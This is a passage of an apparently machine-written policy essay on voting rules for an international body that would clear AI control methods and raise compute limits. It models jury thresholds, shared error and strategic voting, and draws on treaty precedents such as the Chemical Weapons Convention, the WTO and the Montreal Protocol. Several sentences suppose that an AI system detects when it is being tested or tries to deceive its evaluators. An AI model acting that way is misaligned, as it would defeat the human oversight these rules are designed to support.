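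China has been more welcoming to international bodies. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China would have some trouble reconciling that complaint with holding one of only two seats on a council. China and the United States have agreed on at least one principle. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though they created no body to check compliance.

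Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a global deal on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham is presenting Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November 2026, Burnham urged nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

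The United States and China could each stop the G20 from adopting the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham proposes, because both are members and the G20 adopts its declarations by consensus. The compact would cover people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A warning from Britain's AI Security Institute supports the case for some such agreement. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

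## How does the number of votes required change the risk of error?

If every member has a veto, a ruling needs every vote, which is the strictest threshold a board can set. A stricter threshold makes false clearances rarer and false refusals more common. A simple model shows how large these effects are and when requiring more votes stops adding any safety.

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every member is equally accurate and more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares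 the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 90% of the time, and in a group of nine about 98%.

### Nine independent judges

Suppose nine judges vote on whether a method for controlling AI works, and each is right 80% of the time, whether or not the method works. The 80% is invented, but it is close to the 77% agreement with expert labels that the TASTE study estimated for humans.

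If the method does not work, each judge has a 20% chance of wrongly voting to clear it. The chance that exactly j of the nine do so follows the binomial formula:

C(9, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁹⁻ʲ

Here C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of nine. There are 126 ways to pick five, for example, so the chance of exactly five wrong votes is about 1.7%. The chance of a false clearance is the sum of the chances of each number of wrong votes, from the threshold up to nine. A false refusal can happen only when the method works, so 0.8 and 0.2 swap places and the sum covers every count of votes for clearance below the threshold.

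| Votes needed to clear | False clearance, if the method does not work | False refusal, if it works | Odds that it works after exactly this many votes to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.31% | 8.6% | 64 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56% | 16,384 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% | 262,144 to 1 |

Raising the threshold from five votes to seven makes the panel about sixty times less likely to clear a bad method, but the panel then rejects a good one about a quarter of the time. If nine votes were required, it would almost never clear a bad method, but it would reject a good one 87% of the time.

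### How the stakes set the threshold

The odds in the last column assume that, before the vote, the method was as likely to work as not. A judge is four times as likely to vote to clear a method that works (80%) as one that doesn't (20%). Each vote to clear therefore multiplies the odds by four, and each vote against divides them by four. After k votes to clear and 9 − k against, the odds are 4²ᵏ⁻⁹ to 1.

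Only the margin between the two sides affects these odds. A vote of five to four or fifty to forty-nine is no better evidence than one judge's opinion. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general formula and an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. If a treaty let five out of nine judges raise a compute limit, and each judge were right 80% of the time, the decision rule would be right 98% of the time overall, but a five-to-four vote to raise the limit would be wrong one time in five.

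To choose a threshold, the drafters also need to compare the harm from the two errors. Suppose a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false refusal. The panel should then clear the method only if the odds that it works are better than 100 to 1, because at lower odds clearing it has a greater expected harm than refusing it. Six votes give odds of only 64 to 1, so the panel needs seven.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand, but that is a good reason to use it only if the two kinds of error are about equally bad. Criminal courts have long treated them as unequal. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* cites the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating one error as ten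 times as bad as the other would call for six votes out of nine.

The strictest rule can do more harm than a looser one. If a false refusal counts as one unit of harm and a false clearance as 100, the expected harm per ruling is 0.20 units with a threshold of six votes, 0.15 with seven and 0.43 with nine. Requiring all nine votes becomes the best rule only when a false clearance is more than about 16,000 times as bad as a false refusal. Somebody who thinks a false clearance could lead to human extinction may well accept a ratio that high, and within this model they would be right to insist on unanimity.

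The number of votes needed also depends on the odds the judges start with. If they had good reason beforehand to put the odds at 20 to 1 against the method, the votes would have to supply odds of 2,000 to 1 in its favor to reach the same standard, which would take eight votes.

### One flaw that misleads everybody

The weakest assumption in the model is that the judges err independently. Members of an AI panel would read the same test results, and many would have learned the same methods from the same people. A secret ballot would not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same misleading evidence.

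Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flawed test makes a useless control method look sound to all nine judges. Otherwise they vote independently, as before. Under majority rule, the chance of a false clearance is now 5% plus 95% of 2.0%, or about 6.9%. If all nine votes are required, the chance is still 5.0%, roughly 100,000 times what it would be if the judges always voted independently.

Adding more judges wouldn't eliminate the risk of error if they all relied on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to meet the standard of "no reasonable doubt", depending on how strict that standard is. They think shared evidence is normal in courtrooms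 and in many expert panels.

Adding a second, different test can reduce the risk of error much more than raising the threshold. Suppose the panel uses two tests with separate designs, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, and one sound test is enough for the judges to vote independently. Both tests would mislead the panel only 0.25% of the time. With seven votes required, the chance of a false clearance would fall from 5.0% to about 0.3%. If the panel instead kept the single test and raised the threshold from seven votes to nine, false clearances would barely change, while false refusals would rise from about 25% to 82%. The second test helps less if it relies on the same assumptions as the first. For example, if two laboratories both assume that a model cannot tell when it is being tested, and that assumption is wrong, both tests will be flawed, so they should be counted as one test here.

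Shared error also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the method works. If the method does not work, the chance of nine votes to clear it is about 5%, almost all of it from the chance that the test is flawed. If the method works, the chance is about 18%. A unanimous vote therefore gives odds of only about 3.5 to 1 that the method works, compared with 262,144 to 1 without shared error. A vote of seven to two still gives odds of 1,024 to 1, because a flawed test would have misled the two dissenters as well.

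This is partly an artefact of the example, since one or two people would probably notice a real flaw. But the same effect appears in a model of police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). If one line-up in 10,000 is biased so that witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Under an ancient Jewish rule, the Sanhedrin court acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. *When consensus acquits* defends that rule for courts whose judges may have been captured by an outside interest, because an honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when every judge agrees. An AI treaty could require outsiders to re-examine the tests before a unanimous clearance takes effect, without going as far as treating unanimity as a refusal. This would be especially useful if all the major powers wanted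 to resume training.

A panel of AI models gives some idea of how large shared error can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

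Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, which is the number of independent judges who would provide the same amount of information:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number of effective votes above 2.6. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same developer, and giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly improved the panel's answers.

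People did better, but they were not independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provided between four and six effective votes. Their task was far from AI safety, and a count of effective votes is only a rough guide. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same correlation between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracies, depending on how their errors are linked. Errors can be linked, for example, when members copy a dominant member, known as an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that kind of influence into ordinary measures of correlation. Choosing nine members from nine countries for an AI panel therefore achieves little if they all defer to the same famous chair or read only the developer's own report.

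### Members who would object to anything

A government may also object for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as protecting an industry or winning a concession. Suppose each of a board's n members has a 10% chance of doing this, independently of the others, and one objection is enough to stop a clearance. If members otherwise vote correctly, a justified clearance passes with probability 0.9ⁿ.

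A two-member body, like the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, would approve a sound clearance 81% of the time. That falls to 21% with 15 members, the size of the UN Security Council, and to 2.5% with 35, the size of the IAEA's Board. The 10% is again an invented figure, but it is not implausible, given that three of the Board's 35 members voted against its 2025 finding on Iran.

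These objections stop false clearances just as often, so a board of 35 with a consensus rule would grant very few of them, but only because it would refuse nearly everything. A permanent ban could do the same without a board. If the same 35 members needed 27 votes, slightly over three-quarters, a sound clearance would pass about 99% of the time, because it would take nine such objections to block it.

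Governments also tend to object in groups. If the 35 members formed five blocs that each acted as one, a sound clearance would survive 59% of the time under the consensus rule. Correlation helps sound clearances survive here because it leaves fewer separate chances of an objection, although it makes a panel's judgement worse.

If a clearance fails, the board can try again. If each of the 15 members has a fresh 10% chance of objecting every year, a sound clearance would take about five years on average to pass. But a government with a lasting reason to object will probably object every year, which could block the clearance indefinitely.

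### Voting as if one vote decided everything

So far, we have assumed that members who go by the evidence also vote honestly. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a juror who wants only the correct verdict may have a reason to vote dishonestly, and that requiring unanimity can then increase the risk of convicting an innocent defendant, which it was meant to reduce.

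Suppose clearance needs all nine votes, and one judge has privately found a worrying result. That judge's vote matters only if the other eight all vote to clear, since otherwise the method won't be cleared. If those eight are honest, their votes give odds of 65,536 to 1 that the method works. The worrying result divides those odds by four, which still leaves 16,384 to 1. The judge therefore votes to clear the method and keeps quiet about the result.

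The trouble is that the other judges can reason in the same way. If all of them voted to clear whatever they had seen, their votes would contain no information, and it would make sense to be honest again. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. In this one, a judge with a worrying result votes to clear with some probability s, which satisfies:

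((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))⁸ = 4L

L is how many times worse a false clearance is than a false refusal. The fraction compares another judge's chance of voting to clear if the method works with their chance of doing so if it doesn't.

If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and a judge who has seen a problem votes to clear anyway about 75% of the time. Unanimity then gives a false clearance 13% of the time and a false refusal 37% of the time, compared with 2.0% for each under majority rule with honest voting.

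If a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, judges under a unanimity rule vote yes despite a worrying result about 25% of the time. The chance of a false clearance is then 0.028%, barely lower than the 0.031% with honest voting and a threshold of seven, while the chance of a false refusal is 77% rather than 26%. In this model, a threshold that fits the stakes also encourages honest voting. With a threshold of seven, a judge's vote matters only if the other eight have split six to two in favor. Adding one worrying result to that split gives odds of 64 to 1 in the method's favor, below the 100 to 1 needed to clear it, so a judge who sees a worrying result has reason to vote no.

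Critics have attacked nearly every assumption behind this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people may be unable or unwilling to reason this way, and may simply care about voting sincerely. A scientist whose vote is published would probably not want to be on record as clearing a method they believed was dangerous.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds two features of real trials to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model, and finds that either one can make honest voting rational and unanimity the best rule. One is the mistrial. If jurors cannot agree, the court may try the defendant again instead of acquitting, so a juror who holds out does not settle the case. An AI board that leaves the limit in place whenever its members disagree is closer to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's original jury, where disagreement leads to acquittal, unless the treaty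 makes the board vote again soon.

The other feature is discussion before the vote. A judge who has found a problem can tell the others, and they can all vote on the combined evidence. But according to *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, unanimity can support full sharing of information only if everybody knows that all the members have identical preferences, a condition the United States and China would not meet. However, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, changed the model's assumptions about how pieces of evidence fit together and found that members could then share all their information and vote honestly in many cases, even if they might disagree about the decision afterwards.

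Experiments support part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each a private clue about which of two states was true. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as predicted. The groups' verdicts matched the prediction less closely, because unanimity still led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

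*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. The rules produced quite different results when members could not talk, but allowing them to talk reduced the differences considerably and improved the decisions. Diplomats might share less information than these volunteers did, however, because they follow instructions from their governments and have secrets to protect.

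Strategic voting therefore seems a smaller worry for scientists who publish their evidence than for governments that each rely on their own intelligence services. However, publishing makes judges more likely to share the same mistake, because they have all read the same evidence. It is probably still worthwhile, since a judge who hears about a flaw can correct for it.

### Unknown accuracy, different stakes and the option to wait

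The right threshold depends heavily on how accurate the members of an AI panel would be, which nobody knows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, meeting the 100-to-1 standard takes eight votes instead of seven. At 60%, even nine votes give odds of only 38 to 1, so no voting rule would justify a clearance. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns against applying the theorem without specific evidence that the voters are competent.

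Judges might also be worse at spotting danger than at recognising safety, particularly if an AI system is trying to deceive them. Suppose each judge correctly clears a working method 80% of the time but wrongly clears a useless one 60% of the time. Nine judges are then only about 13 times as likely to clear a working method unanimously as a useless one. Drafters could estimate these figures by hiding faults in models and counting how many the panel finds, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

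The model also assumes that the members agree on how much worse a false clearance is than a false refusal. A government that considers it ten times as bad will want a threshold of six votes, while one that considers it 2,000 times as bad will want eight. A calculation cannot settle that disagreement, but it can show each government which ratio its preferred threshold implies.

A real panel can usually wait for more evidence. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that keeps investigating until enough members agree on one of two options. They find that majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members, and that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. This makes a high threshold more attractive than the table of nine judges suggests, because many of the table's false refusals would only be delays,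 provided that new evidence arrives and the international agreement survives in the meantime.

Repeated votes also give supporters of a clearance more chances to win by luck. If nine judges with independent errors vote afresh every year on a method that does not work, a threshold of five votes gives an 18% chance of at least one false clearance within ten years, and a threshold of seven gives a 0.3% chance. Repeated votes would add less risk if the same judges kept making the same mistakes, but an agreement that lets members raise the question often should still require more votes than one that lets them raise it rarely.

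## Which rules lie between a simple majority and a veto?

The side that wants to change the default outcome has to find the number of votes set by the threshold, as the snapback on Iran showed. Five other treaties combine thresholds and defaults in ways that an AI agreement could borrow, and four of them have been in force since the 1990s or earlier.

### Two ways to send inspectors

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the OPCW's Executive Council has twelve hours to block the inspection. Three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, must vote to block it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected take no part in the decision.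 If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must still vote to block it, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them disagree, abstain or miss the meeting.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, requires a state that requests an on-site inspection to win approval for it. According to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), at least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour within 96 hours of the request. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, and the 30-vote threshold is halfway between a simple majority of the Council (26) and two-thirds (34). The text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, sets two-thirds as the Council's ordinary rule for matters of substance.

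An evenly divided Council would thus let a chemical inspection go ahead and stop a nuclear one. But the test-ban treaty changes its default once inspectors have arrived:

| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | If the votes are not there |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Continue after the first progress report, due within 25 days | 26 to stop it | The inspection continues |
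| Drill for samples | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | The inspection ends |
| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | 34 to refuse | The inspection ends |

The more intrusive steps need a positive vote, while an inspection already under way continues unless a majority votes to stop it. This pattern seems sensible, but it is untested because the treaty is not in force. Although the inspection procedure has no vetoes, the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can prevent the procedure from ever applying. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified.

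The chemical weapons rule is in force, but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent and of running a secret programme to make such agents. It asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury but did not request an inspection in Russia. A government that requests an inspection has to explain its suspicions, which may expose its sources. If the inspectors find nothing, it has helped to clear its rival. An easy voting rule doesn't remove these risks. An AI agreement could let the inspectorate start a challenge inspection itself, so that no government would have to make the accusation.

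### Trade rulings that only the winner could stop

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because members, including the loser, had to adopt it by consensus. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) reversed this rule. A panel, usually of three people, hears the case, and members must adopt its report within 60 days of receiving it unless one side appeals or they decide by consensus to reject it. METI, Japan's trade ministry, calls this the "negative consensus method". Rejecting a report would require the winner's agreement, and no report has ever been rejected this way.

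The same method applies to setting up a panel, after a short delay. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including Brazil, agrees to block it.

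Appointing the seven judges who hear appeals still required ordinary consensus. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, as St. James notes in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. Two judges' terms ended in December 2019, leaving one judge when each appeal needs three. The European Union dates the breakdown from 11 December 2019 in the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

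An appeal suspends the panel's report until the appeal is decided. The appeals court now has no judges, so a government that loses can once again block a ruling, this time by filing an appeal that keeps the report from ever taking effect. The United States filed such an appeal in February 2026 over a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

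At the meeting in November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies among its appeal judges, and the United States again declined. It argues that the judges created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It had few other ways to act on this complaint. A government that thought the judges were exceeding their powers needed the winner's consent to reject a ruling, but it could block the appointment of new judges on its own.

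Some members have agreed to settle appeals between themselves by arbitration instead. Others ask for more time to negotiate. China and Türkiye, for example, have asked the WTO to delay adopting a report on electric vehicles until 17 December 2026. The United States supported a similar request in another case in April, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would end appeals to a court that has no judges.

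If an AI panel's findings took effect automatically, governments would have the same reason to interfere with its membership. The treaty could let members stay in office until replaced, or let a majority fill vacancies. It should also specify what happens to a finding under appeal when nobody can hear the appeal. A finding that tightens the limit should probably stand, and one that loosens it should wait.

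### Mining plans that two governments could save

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company that wants to mine there submits a plan of work to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members are experts elected by the Authority's Council of 36 governments. The Commission decides by a majority of those voting.

If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each of four chambers. If the Council reaches no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Opponents of a mine therefore have to gather the votes before the deadline. If the Commission recommends against a plan or makes no recommendation, supporters have to gather the votes instead, under the Council's usual rule for questions of substance.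 ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces this part of the 1994 agreement.

Three of the chambers have only four members each. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes them as representing major consumers of the metals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters of the metals. Two governments in one of these chambers can deny the opponents a majority there, so a plan could survive even if the other 34 members of the Council voted to reject it. In theory, 21 of the 41 experts and two of the 36 governments could be enough to get a mine approved.

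The Authority had received no application for commercial mining by July 2026, so nobody has tested the rule on the decision that matters most. Another default in the 1994 agreement has already caused a dispute. A government may give the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, after which the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, used this clause in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished, and governments disagree about whether the Council may still refuse an application. The Council again failed to finish the rules in July 2026, by which time 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause on mining.

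The recent disputes began in April 2025, when President Trump ordered US agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, on which the Authority is based. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then sought US permission through its American subsidiary, although two of its other subsidiaries held exploration contracts from the Authority. In July 2025 the Council asked the Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. A draft of the request, quoted by Terra Daily, referred to actions "contrary to the multilateral legal framework".

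The two subsidiaries sued the Authority over the inquiry. These were the first contested cases to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered provisional measures without deciding who was right, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Two days later, on the Commission's recommendation, the Council approved a five-year extension for one of the subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

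Critics objected that the American subsidiary was pursuing mining in the same areas outside the Authority's rules, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. Many governments on the Council preferred to keep the contract extension separate from that objection. Brazil's delegate said that approving the extension "constitutes no pronouncement whatsoever" on whether contractors had complied. France, Germany and others insisted that the approval must not limit any later action.

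The Council's vote to extend the contract shows how an approval can go ahead while an inquiry into the same applicant is still open. It doesn't show that the high threshold defeated opponents, because the Council acted under a different clause from the one on new plans. Separating the approval from the inquiry is fair to a company that may be innocent, and a few more years of exploration will have little effect. An AI body would take a larger risk if it approved a training run by a developer under investigation for hiding its previous one. If the body's rules included a deadline like the Authority's 60 days, the clock should stop during an investigation.

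### Majorities in both groups

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can change the timetable for a chemical it already covers by adopting an adjustment. The adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.

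This is a double majority, and it protects groups rather than individual governments. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the members, so they could reach two-thirds on their own, but they cannot set deadlines for everybody without a majority of the developed countries. The original 1987 rule required two-thirds of members accounting for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users. Governments replaced it in 1990, while they were trying to bring in more developing countries.

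Members have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus. A 1997 adjustment moved developed countries' deadline for giving up methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, from 2010 to 2005. The unused voting rule probably encouraged compromise, as on the IAEA's Board, though it is hard to know how much it contributed.

Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could make the same distinction by requiring a double majority to change an existing compute limit and ratification to add a new kind of restriction.

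The Protocol also allows exemptions from the methyl bromide ban for "critical" uses. A government has to show that its farmers have no technically and economically feasible alternative and that losing the gas would cause significant market disruption. A committee of technical experts assesses each request, crop by crop, and the members decide. The double-majority rule for adjustments does not apply to exemptions, but the applicant still has to persuade the other members because the ban stays by default.

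For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States asked to use about 39% of what it had used in 1991. Members could not agree on the exemptions in Nairobi in November 2003. At a special meeting the following March, they allowed the United States 35%, or 8,942 tonnes. They capped new supplies at 30%, and the rest had to come from stockpiles. The US exemption was about two-thirds of the total allowed to the eleven countries that received exemptions.

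The exemptions for methyl bromide shrank as farmers adopted substitutes. The United States, the largest user, was at first allowed to keep more than a third of its former consumption, which made the ban look rather weak, but by 2016, the last year it sought an exemption, the amount had fallen below 1% of its 1991 consumption. Because each exemption covered a limited period, American growers had to reapply repeatedly, and the experts could take new alternatives into account. Exemptions from an AI limit could work in the same way, but a developer would still have the model after its exemption ended, whereas a farmer stops using the gas.

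### Raising an AI limit under each rule

Suppose an AI board has 40 member governments, 20 with large AI industries and 20 without. An expert panel has proposed raising the compute limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and all 40 members vote. The table shows each treaty's rule scaled to this board, with two groups of members in place of the Seabed Authority's four chambers. For comparison, a simple majority would require 21 votes and unanimity 40.

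| Source of the rule | Votes that decide | Fewest supporters with which the limit rises | If the board does nothing | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | 40 to reject | 1 | The limit rises | False clearance |
| International Seabed Authority | 27 to reject, with at least 11 from each group | 10, if all are in one group | The limit rises | False clearance |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 to reject | 11 | The limit rises | False clearance |
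| Test-ban treaty | 24 to approve | 24 | The limit stays | False refusal |
| Montreal Protocol | 27 to approve, with at least 11 from each group | 27 | The limit stays | False refusal |

Under the WTO's rule, once the panel had proposed raising the limit, a single government could raise it for the whole world, and the government hosting the most ambitious developer would almost certainly do so. The rules from the Seabed Authority and the Chemical Weapons Convention are less extreme, but both would let the limit rise even if more than two-thirds of the board opposed it.

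The Montreal rule works the opposite way from the Seabed Authority's, because ten opponents in one group are enough to keep the limit where it is. One advantage is that it gives countries without AI companies, whose people would share the danger, a collective say that the leading powers could not override. It also protects countries with AI industries from being outvoted by the rest. No single government could hold up a sound clearance or sell its consent, though ten acting together could.

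The United States and China would probably dislike being two votes in a chamber of twenty, so drafters could offer them a smaller one. In a chamber of four, as at the Seabed Authority, any two members can block a majority, and in a chamber of two, either member can. A double majority can therefore be almost as loose as an ordinary supermajority or as strict as a veto, depending on the size of the smallest chamber.

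### Why an inspection can start by default

Inspections should be approved by default because evidence can disappear during a delay. After an underground nuclear test, the aftershocks die away and the radioactive gases that reveal the test decay, some within weeks. The operators of a secret data centre could delete records or move chips much faster. Delay helps the accused, so it makes sense to send inspectors while governments are still arguing.

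The harm from a mistaken inspection is also limited. The inspected country suffers some disruption and may lose secrets, though the Chemical Weapons Convention lets it shield sensitive information unrelated to the accusation. The visit ends, and the inspectors' report helps to correct the mistake that led to it. If the accusation was abusive, the Council can consider making the accuser pay the costs.

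A mistaken permission to train a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, because somebody can copy the model and the first clear evidence of the mistake may be the harm itself. A default of approval would also raise the limit whenever the board failed to reach a decision. If members boycotted a meeting or quarrelled over the chair until the deadline passed, the limit would rise without anyone having judged the evidence. Such events are fairly common in international bodies and have no bearing on whether a control method works.

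Small projects could have a more lenient rule. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of 10²² FLOP cannot start until two inspectors sign, and they have no deadline. Letting such a run start after 60 days unless the inspectors give a reason to refuse it would spare a university a long wait. The risk would be small provided that the developer was not under investigation and the compute limit for this rule stayed well below the level that worries the experts.

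Rules that favour action are also useful for tightening restrictions. If a panel proposed to lower the limit or stop a training run, the change could take effect unless three-quarters of the board rejected it, and the harm from a mistake would mostly be delay. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, either Council member can cancel a pause. If cancelling required both, the US government could no longer cancel a pause on an American laboratory's training run by itself, but the run could still continue if China also wanted it to.

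## How much discretion can the deciders be given?

A voting rule sets how many members must agree, but not how much discretion they have in judging the evidence. A board with no discretion could only check whether a test result had passed a fixed threshold, while one with unlimited discretion could keep a compute limit indefinitely or lift it at any time without breaching the treaty.

### Rules and standards

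Lawyers call a precise command a rule and a broad one a standard. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge works out what a standard required afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, so it makes more sense for a question that comes up often.

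By this reasoning, an AI agreement should have rules for approving training runs, because inspectors might do that every week. The same reasoning favors a standard for relaxing the limit, because a board might consider that only once in several years, with different evidence each time. But rivals would be concerned about more than cost, because a standard lets whoever applies it decide most of what it requires, and the United States and China may not trust the same judge.

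The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a rule. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. They point out that a number avoids arguments about wording, as the 150-kiloton cap did in the 1974 treaty on American and Soviet underground nuclear tests.

Developers would look for ways around the limit, and the draft has rules against several. It counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so that a developer cannot shrink the count by switching to a less precise number format. It also forbids owners from splitting up a cluster of chips to escape monitoring. But the limit covers only the compute used to train a model. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI's o-series models began a trend of getting better results by using more compute when a model answers, and a developer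 at the limit could do the same.

A compute limit can also go out of date suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After another such discovery, a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and reach a capability that had previously required 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

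Standards can be harder to enforce than rules. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test directly. To make this standard enforceable, the draft adds a rule that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

Deciders may also need discretion to apply a threshold that looks like a clear rule. Since 2023, Anthropic's policy has been to add stricter safeguards when a model passes set levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that these levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show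 that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) also clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, after readers pointed out unclear wording.

When Anthropic was unsure about biological risk, it applied the stricter safeguards. But two governments with the same ambiguous results might each prefer the interpretation that favoured its own companies, and a board might be stricter with one country's developers than with another's.

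### Automatic reports or the Board's judgement

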